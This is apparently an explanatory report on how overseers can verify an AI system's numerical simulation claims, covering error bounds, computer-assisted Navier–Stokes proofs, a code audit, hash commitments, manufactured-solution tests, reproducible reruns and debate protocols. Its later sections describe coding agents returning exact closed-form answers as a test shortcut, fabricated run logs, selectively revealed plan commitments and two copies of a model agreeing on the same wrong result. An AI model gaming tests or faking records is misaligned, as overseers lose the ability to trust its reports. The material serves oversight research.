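| Same, with all cells stretched about 16-fold | 1.40 | 10.43 | 0.88 | 2.30 |
| Thin boundary layer, grid too coarse | 2.40 | – | 0.41 | 1.74 |
| L-shaped domain with a sharp inner corner | 1.10 | – | 1.05 | 0.99 |

The boundary-layer row matters most for oversight. The solution there changes too steeply for the grid, and the recovery estimator, which is popular and takes little compute, gave less than half the true error. The flux bound was loose but still indicated an error of the right size. The Bank–Weiser estimator was sharper there and on the regular grid, but on the L-shaped domain it fell slightly below the true error, and nothing in its output showed this.

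The flux bound also works when nobody knows the exact solution. On grids of a domain shaped like the letter A, it showed that the energy error was at most 28.1% of the computed solution's energy norm with 1,327 cells, and at most 10.5% with 7,924. Chouly and colleagues also tried six of the usual measures of grid quality, but none correlated strongly with how sharp the bound was in each cell, so these measures can't replace it.

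The guarantee has conditions that the balance check doesn't test. The overseer has to confirm separately that the load, the stiffness and the shape of the part are the intended ones. The computed solution must also match the prescribed boundary values exactly, but programs often only interpolate them. The L-shaped test was designed to break this condition. The balance check still passed and the bound stayed above the true error, but the theorem no longer guaranteed that it would.

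### From the energy error to the quantity of interest

Engineers rarely ask for the energy error. Suppose the claim is about the rod's average displacement. The exact value is 1/12, or 0.0833, and the four-element solution gives 0.0781, so the error is 0.0052.

Becker and Rannacher's dual-weighted residual method estimates this error directly. It solves a second problem, called the adjoint or dual problem, in which the quantity of interest takes the place of the load. The solution z gives the effect on that quantity of a little extra load at each point. Weighting the residual by z and adding up then gives the error in the quantity of interest, as *Dual Weighted Residual-driven adaptive mesh refinement to enhance biomechanical simulations* (2025) shows for linear problems:

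J(u) − J(u_h) = r(z)

Here J is the quantity of interest, u_h is the computed solution, and r(z) is the weighted residual. For the rod, r(z) is the integral of z − u_h′z′. The average weights every point equally, so the adjoint load is also 1, and z equals u in this case.

The equation is exact, but it contains the exact z, which is as hard to find as the exact u. Solving the adjoint problem on the same four elements gives an estimate of exactly zero, because the finite-element method makes the weighted residual zero for every z that the grid can represent. Solving it on eight elements gives an estimate of 0.0039, or 75% of the true error. Quadratic elements give the full 0.0052, but only because z is a parabola in this example.

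The result is therefore only an estimate of the error. *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity* (Endtmayer, Langer and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition, called saturation, under which a bound follows. If the richer computation has at most b times the error of the original one, where b is below 1, then the true error is at most the estimate divided by 1 − b. On the rod b is 1/4, so the bound is 0.0039/0.75 = 0.0052, which is the true error. But an overseer would normally have to know the true error to know b. Endtmayer and colleagues know of no general way to verify saturation and cite cases where it fails, though others have proved it for particular equations and quantities. Nonlinear problems add a remainder term, which most work neglects because it is usually much smaller.

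The exact adjoint is generally unknown in time-dependent problems too. *Splitting Schemes for ODEs with Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (2026) applies the method to systems of ordinary differential equations and approximates the error in the adjoint by the difference between two interpolations.

A guaranteed alternative is to multiply a flux bound for the original problem by one for the adjoint problem. For the rod, both bounds can be 0.0878, and their product, 0.0077, is a valid upper limit on the error, which is 0.0052. In Chouly and colleagues' tests on an average over a small square, the product was about 2.5 times the true error on regular grids and 4.7 times on the most stretched one. But Zhang (2026), in *Signed QoI Gaps for Goal-Oriented Error Estimation*, found products up to several hundred times too large. The product does not account for where the two errors lie or whether their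 contributions cancel. For example, a large error at one end of a part may hardly affect a quantity measured at the other.

Zhang computes the quantity of interest twice from the same run, once from the displacements and once with the fluxes in place of the gradients, and uses the difference between the two values as the error estimate. If the exact value lies between them, the difference is between one and two times the larger of their errors. If both values err in the same direction by nearly the same amount, the difference can be close to zero while both are wrong. In the experiments, the difference followed the error closely, and Zhang uses it to decide when to stop refining the grid.

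Unlike the flux bound, this estimate depends on who supplied the flux. If the flux is the derivative of the computed solution, the two values are equal and the estimate is zero, whatever the true error. An overseer who relies on the estimate must either know that the program computed the flux independently or recompute the flux. The product bound is safe to accept from anyone, but it may be too loose to settle the claim.

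Neither bound applies directly to the peak stress in the bracket. The proof of the product bound requires a quantity that depends linearly on the solution and stays finite whenever the energy is finite. The peak stress meets neither condition, but an average stress over a stated small region meets both. To give a guaranteed bound, a system would have to make its claim about such an average, and the overseer would then have to judge whether the average answers the question about permanent bending.

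### How bounds grow over time

In a time-dependent simulation, an error made early affects everything that follows. Suppose the exact solution satisfies y′ = F(y) and the computed one satisfies the same equation with a residual of at most ε per unit of time. Let L be a number such that F(a) and F(b) never differ by more than L times the distance between a and b. The error then grows at a rate of at most L times its current size, plus ε. If it starts at zero, it is bounded at time T by

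error ≤ ε·(exp(LT) − 1)/L

With ε = 0.000001, L = 1 and T = 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the bound is about 0.02, which may well be good enough. With L = 10, the factor is about 2.7·10⁴² and the bound is useless. Reducing the bound to 0.02 would require a residual near 10⁻⁴⁴, far below what ordinary computer arithmetic can resolve.

Such a bound must hold for every equation with the given L, so it may be much larger than the actual error for the one at hand. For y′ = −y, L is also 1, but nearby solutions approach each other. The proof still works if L measures only how fast solutions can separate, and for this equation that rate is −1. The same formula then gives an error of at most 0.000001 at any time. This approach can often tighten the bound for heat conduction and other processes that smooth out differences, but in chaotic flows nearby solutions do separate exponentially.

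Many nonlinear equations have no single L, because the growth rate depends on the solution itself. A bound may then hold only under a condition that the overseer has to check. Brunk, Giesselmann and Tscherpel (2025), in *A posteriori existence of strong solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations in 3D*, illustrate this with y′ = y², whose solution starting from 1 becomes infinite at t = 1. They compute two numbers from the finished run. A is the squared residual integrated over time, and M is the exponential of the integral of 4|ŷ| + 1, where ŷ is the computed solution. If

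8·(1 + T)·√(8AM) ≤ 1

then the squared error never exceeds 2AM up to time T. To reach T = 0.5, A has to be below about 0.00003. To reach 0.9, it has to be about 1,500 times smaller, because M grows rapidly as the solution does. When the condition holds, it also proves that the solution exists up to time T. When it fails, nothing follows, and the computed solution may be good or bad.

Brunk and colleagues derive a condition of the same kind for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of ordinary fluids. Every term in it is computable, but the condition still depends exponentially on time, and they expect it to work only over short intervals. Their flow also repeats periodically in all directions, with no walls or wing.

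### Which equations have guaranteed bounds today

The strongest guarantees cover steady diffusion, such as heat conduction or slow flow through porous rock. For linear problems of this type with symmetric equations, flux-based bounds have a constant of one, and *Optimal complexity of adaptive FEM for second-order linear elliptic PDEs* (2026) uses them to guide grid refinement. Prager and Synge wrote about elasticity, but Chouly and colleagues still list it among the extensions of their work to distorted grids, so the error is harder to bound for the bracket than for the rod.

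The solution can also come from methods other than standard finite elements. *A new family of a posteriori error estimates* (2025) generalizes the identity to methods that allow the solution to jump from one cell to the next. Finite-volume programs already balance what flows in and out of each cell, so for diffusion problems they supply a flux with little extra computation. They don't produce a continuous solution to compare it with, but a program can construct one by local averaging.

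Nonlinear problems can have equally strong error bounds if the solution minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) energy. A flux that satisfies the balance condition then gives a lower limit on the minimum energy, and the computed solution gives an upper limit. The difference between these limits bounds the error. *A Priori and A Posteriori Error Identities for Vectorial Problems* (2026) extends this argument to problems with several unknown fields, including some with abrupt changes in behaviour.

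Guaranteed error bounds exist even for a complicated time-dependent problem, the flow of several fluids with several chemical components through porous rock. Vohralík and Yousef (2025), in *A posteriori error estimates and adaptivity for locally conservative methods*, give a bound that holds at every time step and after every solver iteration. It separates the errors due to the grid, the time step, the treatment of nonlinear terms and the algebraic solver, so an overseer can see whether a stated solver tolerance was tight enough. To avoid a large stability constant, Vohralík and Yousef define the error so that it is tied as directly as possible to the residual. An overseer who cares about the oil produced by one well would still need a way to turn this bound into a bound on the error in that well's production.

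For other equations, the error bound again depends on a stability constant. In wave problems, for example, a flux can bound the residual without an unknown constant, as *A posteriori error estimates for the finite element discretization of second-order PDEs* (2025) shows for unbounded domains. But bounding the error from the residual still requires the stability constant, which can be large near resonance. *A posteriori error control for a finite volume scheme* (2025) proves stability, under stated assumptions, for a model of ions moving through a solvent. In the tests, the resulting bound shrank at the same rate as the error.

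When a fluid carries heat or chemicals faster than they spread, the solution can become very steep. The bounds in *A posteriori error estimates for Runge-Kutta discontinuous Galerkin approximations* (2025) remain valid for nonlinear problems of this kind, but their stability factor depends on the steepest slope of a smoothed version of the computed solution. If the exact solution's slope is unbounded, refining the grid may not make the bound smaller.

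Shock waves are harder still because the solution jumps. Even in one dimension, *Conditional a priori error estimates* (2025) has to assume that the total up-and-down movement of the computed solution stays limited as the grid is refined. Good schemes seem to behave this way in many cases, but the paper calls the property "notoriously difficult to prove" for general systems. An AI system therefore currently can't supply a useful guaranteed bound for a supersonic wing or turbulent flow around a car, so the overseer has to rely on grid convergence studies and dual-weighted estimates instead.

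## When can a simulation become part of a proof?

Even a guaranteed error bound can be slightly off, because the computer that evaluates it rounds its numbers. This hardly matters for a bracket, but mathematicians now use simulations to prove theorems about fluids, and a proof can't contain an error of unknown size, however small. So they bound every rounding error. They also have to show that the equations have an exact solution near the computed one, which we could take for granted with the rod.

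### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and stores 1/3 as [0.333, 0.334]. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.999 and 1.002, which round outward to [0.999, 1.01]. The interval is wide, but it is certain to contain the correct answer, 1.

The same rules work for a range of inputs. If x lies between 1.3 and 1.5, then x² lies between 1.69 and 2.25. One calculation covers every x in the range, so a program can bound a residual over a whole cell of the grid. Sampling can't do this, because a residual that is tiny at a million points may be large between them.

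Interval arithmetic can produce intervals much wider than necessary. If x lies in an interval of width 0.2, a program computes x − x as [−0.2, 0.2] instead of 0, because the rules treat the two copies of x as unrelated. Over the many operations of a long simulation, the intervals can become too wide to be useful. A common remedy is to run the simulation in ordinary arithmetic and use intervals only to check the finished solution.

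### From an approximate solution to an exact one

A small residual does not prove that a solution exists. Putting x = 0 into the equation x² + 0.0001 = 0 leaves a residual of only 0.0001, but no real number solves the equation.

A fixed-point argument supplies the missing condition. Write the equation as F(x) = 0, the computed solution as x̄, and the exact solution, if there is one, as x̄ + e. Expanding F around x̄ gives

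F(x̄) + A·e + N(e) = 0

Here F(x̄) is the residual, A is the linearized problem (for a single unknown, the slope of F at x̄), and N(e) contains the terms in e². Rearranging gives

e = −A⁻¹·(F(x̄) + N(e))

The right-hand side turns any guess for e into a new guess. Let δ be an upper limit on the residual, K the largest factor by which A⁻¹ can magnify anything, and q a number such that N(e) is never larger than q·e². K plays the part of the stability constant. A guess no larger than r then produces a new guess no larger than K·(δ + q·r²). Now suppose that some r satisfies both

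K·(δ + q·r²) ≤ r

2·K·q·r < 1

The first inequality ensures that the new guess is again no larger than r, and the second that any two guesses move closer together at every step. Repeated guessing therefore settles on one value, which solves the equation exactly. So exactly one solution lies within r of x̄. A suitable r exists whenever 4·K²·q·δ < 1. For a linear equation, q is zero and the error is at most K·δ, as in the simplest residual bounds.

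Take the square root of 2, which solves x² − 2 = 0, and let x̄ be 1.4. The residual is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so δ is 0.04. The slope at 1.4 is 2.8, so K is 1/2.8, or about 0.357. The only term of second order is e² itself, so q is 1. Trying r = 0.0144 gives

(0.04 + 0.0144²)/2.8 = 0.01436 ≤ 0.0144

and 2·K·q·r is about 0.01. The square root of 2 therefore lies between 1.3856 and 1.4144. The true error is 0.01421, so the bound is only about 1% too large.

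Rounding widens the bound but keeps it valid. A computer that kept only two digits would enclose 1.4² in [1.9, 2.0], so the residual would lie between −0.1 and 0. With δ = 0.1 and K rounded up to 0.36, the computer could still prove that the root lies within 0.04 of 1.4.

The test also correctly fails for x² + 2 = 0, which has no real solution, because 4·K²·q·δ equals 1 + 2/x̄², which is above 1 for every starting point. This matters for simulations because a finite set of equations on a grid can have a solution even when the continuous equations have none. But failing the test does not prove that no solution exists. In the search for the square root of 2, starting from 0.5 gives a value of 7, although the root exists.

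### A fluid flow that provably exists

For a differential equation, x̄ and e are functions, and mathematicians measure their size with integrals like the one in the energy error. Cadiot, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-uniqueness of Solutions of the ... Navier-Stokes Equations, II*, used the method to study whether a fluid's initial state always determines its later motion, a question that goes back to 1934. They proved that it does not when the initial state is rough enough, by constructing two different flows that start from the same velocities.

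The construction starts with a flow that spreads out in proportion to the square root of time. In coordinates that spread at the same rate, the flow stands still, so the task is to find a steady solution and a disturbance that grows on top of it. A simulation supplied approximations of both. For the steady flow, δ is 6·10⁻¹², K is 164, q is 0.08, and r is 10⁻⁹. Anyone can check the inequality:

164 × (6·10⁻¹² + 0.08·10⁻¹⁸) = 9.84·10⁻¹⁰ ≤ 10⁻⁹

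Most of the paper's roughly one hundred pages show that the numbers in this line are correct. The residual has to be small everywhere in an infinite space, so Cadiot and colleagues computed the flow out to a distance of about 3,000 units, used explicit formulas beyond that, and accounted for the errors from joining the two. The tiny residual is a sum of much larger terms that nearly cancel, which creates the problem of x − x on a large scale. Their program therefore combines the terms as polynomials before estimating their size.

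The main difficulty was finding K, the bound on the inverse. The linearized problem does not by itself control the error in every direction. Cadiot and colleagues found 26 functions that account for all the possible failures and computed an approximate response to each. The combined error of these responses is at most 0.0005, which is small compared with the argument's margin of 0.1. K is therefore also a result of the simulation and needs its own certificate. K matters more here than extreme accuracy, because with the same K and q, any residual below about 0.0001 would have proved that a solution exists, though with a looser bound on its distance.

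The proof doesn't depend on how anyone found the approximate flow. Cadiot and colleagues mention neural networks as a promising source, and an AI system's guess would work equally well. An overseer can therefore ignore the program that produced x̄ and examine only the program that checks it. Here both the approximate solutions and the checking code are public.

### The unforced Navier–Stokes proof

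On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. That is, a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time with no outside force acting on it. Whether this could happen was one of the Millennium Prize problems. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the pair used Anthropic's Claude models throughout.

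An ordinary simulation could never settle the question, because it can't distinguish an infinite speed from one that is too large for its grid. The proof instead starts with an approximate, discretely self-similar flow built numerically, then uses rigorous perturbation theory to turn it into an exact one. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) calls this one of the expected paths. A discretely self-similar flow repeats itself on ever smaller scales. If each repetition halves the lengths, for example, the equations require speeds to double and the remaining time to fall to a quarter. Infinitely many repetitions therefore fit into a finite time, and the computation only has to cover one of them.

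Alpöge and Buckmaster also published about 600,000 lines of proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Faisal reports that this proof assumes a particular numerical profile exists. Lean therefore checks that if a profile with the stated properties exists, then a smooth flow blows up. The claim that the profile exists relies on the computation, including a separate check in 128-bit interval arithmetic.

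As of 21 November, neither the profile nor the interval check was public. The authors had published a cryptographic hash of the profile and promised to release the file soon. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible, so an overseer can later confirm that the authors have not swapped the file. The hash does not show whether the profile satisfies the required inequalities, so outsiders could check the implication but not the assumption. Faisal adds that the authors had patched the Lean package on the day of release without rebuilding it. An overseer should rebuild the package before relying on it, since an earlier successful check covers only the earlier files.

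Leaving the numerical part outside Lean is reasonable if others can rerun it, but doing so may become less necessary. George's *So, how fast is numerical computation in Lean?* describes a library that does certified interval arithmetic inside Lean. With a single command, the library proved 281 of the 291 statements in a benchmark that the library's developers had not written.

### An audit of a published certificate

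A proof by Elgindi and Pasqualotto shows that rerunning a calculation isn't enough either. Their 2025 paper in *Communications in Mathematical Physics* concerns the same step as the factor of 164 above. They set out to prove that a linearized fluid problem has an inverse, apart from one exceptional direction. The result is used in a larger argument about blow-up in fluids without viscosity. The data and code are public, and the program calculates with exact fractions, so rounding errors can't occur.

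In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, Zheng (2026) compared the paper with its code line by line and found 11 defects that affect the proof. One recorded test is five times too weak. The program never evaluates two of the regions it has to cover, and one formula has two signs reversed. The program also sometimes uses the wrong end of an interval when it multiplies by quantities that can change sign. If a number lies between 2 and 3, its negative lies between −3 and −2, so the new upper limit comes from the old lower limit.

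Zheng showed that the published certificate does not prove the theorem, but did not refute the theorem or the larger argument around it. A corrected and simpler proof is to follow. The journal's refereeing had removed none of the 11 defects, and rerunning the program would reproduce them all. To find them, Zheng had to check whether the code computes the quantity defined in the paper, whether passing each test implies the stated inequality, whether the tests cover the whole domain, and whether errors are propagated correctly.

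Nobody knows how common such defects are, because few people have done audits of this kind. Zheng knows of no earlier independent audit that found several such defects in a published proof in analysis. Such audits are becoming easier, however. Zheng used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the code and compare it with the formulas, but did not count the model's output as evidence. Instead, Zheng gives each finding's location in the source and, where numbers are involved, an exact calculation that others can repeat. An overseer can use AI this way without having to trust it.

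### Does the theorem match the claim?

Even with complete data and a correct checker, an overseer still needs to know that the certified statement is the one in dispute. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth outside force stirs the fluid. Faisal recounts that many experts considered the force a loophole in the wording of the prize problem. Checking that proof more carefully could not have shown whether the equations can blow up without a force.

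The formal and written versions of a proof can also differ. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result does not correspond to the proof in the text, and that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose correctly. Such a mismatch does not make the result false, and Lei and Ren (2026) have since given a new, self-contained proof in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. An overseer who needs only the conclusion can skip the written proof and compare the claim with the formal theorem and its definitions, which is far less work than reading 600,000 lines.

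This comparison includes checking for hidden assumptions. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. For uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formal proof that the Navier–Stokes equations have a weaker kind of solution, the command lists only three standard axioms. The command does not list conditions in the theorem's wording, such as "if this profile exists", so the overseer has to find those by reading the statement.

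### Why most engineering simulations don't qualify

Neither unforced Navier–Stokes proof has to track an error over a long time, because in the right coordinates one flow is steady and the other is periodic. Cadiot and colleagues list similar proofs for steady and periodic flows and for overhanging water waves. An engineer who simulates the turbulent air behind a car usually can't simplify the problem this way. In the earlier example with L = 10 and T = 10, a residual could grow by a factor of about 2.7·10⁴². If K were that large and q were 1, the residual would have to be below about 3·10⁻⁸⁶ to satisfy 4·K²·q·δ < 1.

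Symmetry also helped by reducing the flow studied by Cadiot and colleagues to two space variables, but a car body or a pump housing has no comparable symmetry. Many engineering models also switch abruptly between formulas, such as when two parts touch or when a scheme detects a shock. The linearized problem may not exist at such a switch, in which case there is no K to bound. And if part of a commercial program's model is secret, an outsider can't write down the equations whose residual needs checking.

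A certificate is much more realistic for the bracket because its equations are linear, at least if the claim concerns an average stress. But certifying the stress to nine digits would rarely be useful. If the engineer knows the pump's load only to within 5%, the stress is also uncertain by 5%, or about 11 MPa at the computed peak. Interval arithmetic can carry that uncertainty through the calculation, but it can't reduce the uncertainty or show that the wall is as rigid as the model assumes.

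## Which commitments can an overseer check, and when?

Few engineering simulations can become part of a proof, so an overseer usually has to combine several smaller checks. Some of these checks are possible only at one stage. For example, nobody can show that an AI system chose its grids before it saw the computed stresses unless it recorded the choice at the time.

| Stage | What the AI system hands over | What the check establishes | What it leaves open |
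|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The plan: grids, time steps, scheme, tolerance, quantity of interest, rule for the verdict | The choices came before the result | Whether the choices are good ones |
| In the code | The program and its input files | The program solves its stated equations at the expected order on test problems | Untested options, and whether the equations suit the real system |
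| During the run | Residual histories and hashes of intermediate states | The solver met its tolerance, if the records are genuine | Whether the records come from a real run |
| In the output | The computed solution and the results from every grid | An estimate or bound for the discretization error | Modelling error, and whether the other runs took place |
| By rerunning | Everything needed to restart the run, including random seeds | The declared program produced the reported numbers | How far those numbers are from the continuous solution |

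### Before the run

Some plans contain mistakes that an overseer can find with a pocket calculator. The simple scheme for heat spreading along a line is stable only if α·Δt/(Δx)² is at most 1/2, where Δt is the time step, Δx is the grid spacing, and α measures how quickly the material evens out temperature differences. For steel, α is about 12 mm² per second. Suppose a plan lists spacings of 4, 2 and 1 mm, all with a time step of 0.15 seconds. The largest stable time steps for those spacings are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.04 seconds, so the run on the finest grid will be unstable. The overseer can reject the plan before anyone runs it.

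If the overseer receives the plan before the run, no other technique is needed. A published hash helps when the plan has to stay private at first, when nobody knows yet who will judge the claim, or when the file is too large to send. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of only 32 bytes. As with the Navier–Stokes profile, the system publishes the hash first and the file later. *TOPO* (2024) describes such a scheme for data analysis. The analyst signs and timestamps a hash of the code in advance, and a verifier later confirms that the code and data match their published hashes before rerunning the analysis.

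An overseer should check for three weaknesses when a system commits to a plan by publishing its hash. If the plan is short, anyone can guess its contents, hash each guess and compare, so the system should append a long random string before hashing and reveal the string with the plan. Someone other than the system has to date the hash. A system could also publish the hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the plan that worked, so the overseer should insist on one hash per claim or on seeing every plan.

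### In the code

The method of manufactured solutions tests a program by choosing the answer first and then working out the problem. Suppose a program solves −u″ = f between 0 and 1, with u equal to 0 at both ends. The tester chooses u = sin(πx), which is 0 at both ends, and differentiates it twice to get f = π²·sin(πx). The program receives f and the boundary values and has to recover u. It uses central differences, which replace the equation at each grid point by

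(−U_{i−1} + 2U_i − U_{i+1}) / h² = f_i

This scheme should be second order. The discrete equations have the closed-form solution sin(πx) multiplied by (πh/2)²/sin²(πh/2). The factor is 1.0130 for h = 1/8 and 1.0032 for h = 1/16, so the errors at every grid point are 1.30% and 0.32%, a ratio of 4.02. Because the tester knows the exact solution, two runs are enough to compute the observed order, which is ln 4.02/ln 2 = 2.01.

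Now suppose a bug makes the program take f from the grid point to the left of the correct one. At x = 1/4 the errors become 17.8% and 7.3%. Their ratio is only 2.4, and it approaches 2 on finer grids, which means the program is first order. The program still converges to the right answer, so a tester who checked only for convergence would miss the bug.

The choice of test problem matters too. At the midpoint, x = 1/2, the same faulty program has errors of 6.4% and 1.6%, a ratio of 4.0, because the sine curve is symmetric about that point and the first-order part of the error cancels. A tester should therefore measure the error over the whole grid. Roy also recommends testing with smooth functions whose derivatives don't vanish, with no term of the equations much larger than the others. The errors from iteration and rounding should be at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error,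 or they will distort the observed order.

For example, Roy describes a test of two gas-flow programs on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Both reached second-order accuracy. That result covers only the options tested, on regular rectangular grids. Testing another option that changes the equations requires a new source term. When Roy wrote in 2004, applying the method to shock waves was still an open research problem. If an AI system switches to another scheme, or writes its own code for the walls as some agents did in the sand simulations, the test no longer covers all the code it runs.

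AI systems can prepare these tests. The survey *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes an agent that generates manufactured solutions with their source terms and runs the convergence studies. This saves work, but an overseer shouldn't rely on tests chosen by the system under examination. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 249 trials in which agents finished their work and submitted programs that then failed an independent evaluation.

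An AI system can also work out the exact solution of a manufactured problem from its formula, without solving anything numerically. For example, f = π²·sin(πx) gives u = sin(πx). In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, Linghu and Wang (2026) gave a coding agent 290 manufactured problems, five times each, without forbidding this shortcut. Of the 1,162 runs that passed, 125 returned the exact solution instead of a numerical one. Those answers had relative errors below 10⁻¹⁴, many orders of magnitude smaller than the errors of the real solvers. In a test like this, an error that is far too small for the grid is a warning sign. When the prompt forbade the shortcut, every passing program solved the equation numerically.

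The overseer can close this gap by choosing the test problem only after the system has handed over its program. Linghu and Wang did something similar with problems that have no closed-form solution. They ran finished programs, unchanged, on variants the agents had never seen, with different coefficients or a different corner position. In the two problem families that gave reliable evidence, 30 of 32 programs passed the original task, and all 30 also passed every variant. Programs the researchers had built to store an answer each failed at least one variant.

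A program can pass all these tests and still solve different equations from the ones requested. Song, Liu and colleagues (*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, 2026) look for that mistake by reading the equations from the input file, without running the solver.

### During the run and in the output

While a simulation runs, the system can record the residual after each iteration, the time steps it used and any setting it changed. Roy reports that the fall in the residual closely follows the true iteration error in a wide range of flow problems. A genuine residual history is therefore good evidence that the solver met its tolerance, but the history is a text file that a system could write without running the simulation.

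*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) addresses the same problem in research papers, where reviewers can't tell whether the described code produced the reported numbers. Keita and Homan propose signed records that tie the numbers to an executed computation and that authors can't later alter or deny, and they built software that produces these records. For an AI system's simulation, the recording software would have to run outside the system's control.

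For a steady problem such as the bracket, the overseer does not need the log. The overseer can substitute the final displacements into the discrete equations and check whether the residual is below the stated tolerance, which takes far less work than solving the equations.

The overseer can also recompute the quantity of interest from the stored solution, which would expose a stress taken from the wrong place. Another quick test is to add up the forces at the bolted face, which must balance the load and the bracket's weight. If the system entered a 200 kg pump as a force of 200 newtons instead of about 1,960, the total will be far too small. But a standard finite-element solution satisfies this overall balance on any grid, so the test can't detect a grid that is too coarse.

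To estimate the numerical error, the overseer needs a grid convergence index or, where one exists, a flux-based bound. *AutoNumerics* (2026) presents an AI pipeline that uses a simpler measure for problems with no known solution, the size of the residual of the continuous equations. Even a small residual doesn't bound the error unless the stability constant is known.

### Rerunning the computation

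An overseer who doubts the records can rerun the simulation, in full or in part. In the scheme *TOPO* describes, the system also publishes hashes of its intermediate results, and a verifier recomputes as many of them as their computing resources allow. The system has no advance information about how much the verifier will check.

Random sampling works well against large-scale fabrication. If 1% of the time steps in a run don't follow from the step before, replaying 300 random steps has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If a system altered only one step in 1,048,576, a sample of the same size would find it about once in 3,500 attempts.

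Comparing hashes works only if an honest rerun gives the same digits, and often it doesn't. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A parallel computer may add numbers in a different order each time, and *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) notes that the resulting differences accumulate in iterative programs. The two hashes are then unrelated, even if the results differ only in the last digit.

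In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) showed that these differences can be removed from a very large computation. They distinguish determinism, where the same machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine agree bit for bit. To achieve reproducibility, they fixed the order of every sum and made all machines follow the same rounding conventions. They then trained a language model on six servers for about a month and published a hash for every step. Anyone can replay any step on ordinary hardware and check the result against the published hash. The reproducible software was about five times slower than standard software, even without the hashing. This was a training run, not a physical simulation, but both are long sequences of arithmetic steps.

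### When two AI systems disagree

If two AI systems report different results for the same simulation, the overseer can use their disagreement to find the mistake. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise systems more capable than the judge. Two systems argue until they have narrowed their disagreement to a small point, and the judge only has to settle that point. For simulations, they describe using bisection, which repeatedly halves the disputed stretch of the simulation.

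Suppose two systems agree on the starting state of a simulation with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) time steps, but the second disputes the final state that the first reports. The first system then reports the state after 524,288 steps, halfway through. If the second system accepts that state, the dispute moves to the second half; otherwise, it moves to the first half. The first system next reports the state at the midpoint of the disputed half, and the process repeats. In every round, the two systems agree on the state where the disputed stretch begins and disagree on the state where it ends. After 20 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge replays only that step.

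The judge may not even need the whole step. In the simple heat scheme, the new temperature of a cell depends on three old temperatures:

new = old + k·(left − 2·old + right), with k = α·Δt/(Δx)²

If k is 0.25, the cell was at 50 degrees, and its neighbours were at 20 and 40, the new temperature must be 50 + 0.25·(20 − 100 + 40) = 40, so a system that claimed 43 loses. Some schemes compute all the new values together, so nobody can recompute one cell alone. With those schemes, the second system can point to one discrete equation that the claimed state violates by more than the stated tolerance.

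The states may be large. A flow with 8,388,608 cells and five numbers per cell takes up about 336 megabytes, and a debate needs about 20 such states. The system can send hashes instead. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing the values in each cell, then hashing those hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. To prove later what it had recorded for one cell, the system reveals that cell's values and 23 other hashes (736 bytes), one for each level of the tree, and the judge recomputes the path to the top.

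In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) built a working version for neural networks. Several companies run the same training job and publish hashes of their intermediate states. If the results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they diverge, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. With 20 recorded states at each level of the search, each company repeats less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute. Reproducible arithmetic added about 60% to the running time of a billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, but up to 374% on a smaller one.

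Arun and colleagues' method guarantees the correct result if at least one participant is honest. If both report the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it. This is a risk with AI systems because two copies of one model could easily make the same mistake. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) likewise objects that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful.

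In principle, an overseer can check a simulation without the second system. Chen and colleagues point out that older interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a single untrusted system, already cover computations with a precise mathematical definition. They look for ways to extend such proofs to computations that depend on human judgement, but a simulation by itself doesn't depend on it. The obstacle for simulations is the extra computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a cryptographic proof of a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

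### What the later debate protocols change

The theory in the 2018 paper places no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest system might need more than it has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this problem. Even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, the honest side's work on a computation of T steps is proportional to T·log T, where the logarithm is about 20 for a million steps.

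They also give a version that replaces the 20 rounds of bisection with a single challenge. The first system writes out every step of the computation, the second points to one alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that place. To keep the answers consistent, the participants can question separate copies of each system that can't communicate. The computation may include questions for a person, such as whether a wall is stiff enough to count as rigid, but the number the judge has to put to people doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

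Both versions assume the honest system can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with arguments where it can't. For example, a dishonest system claims that a large number is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A fast test shows the number isn't prime, so both systems know one of these claims is false. Neither can tell which one, because finding the factors would take too long.

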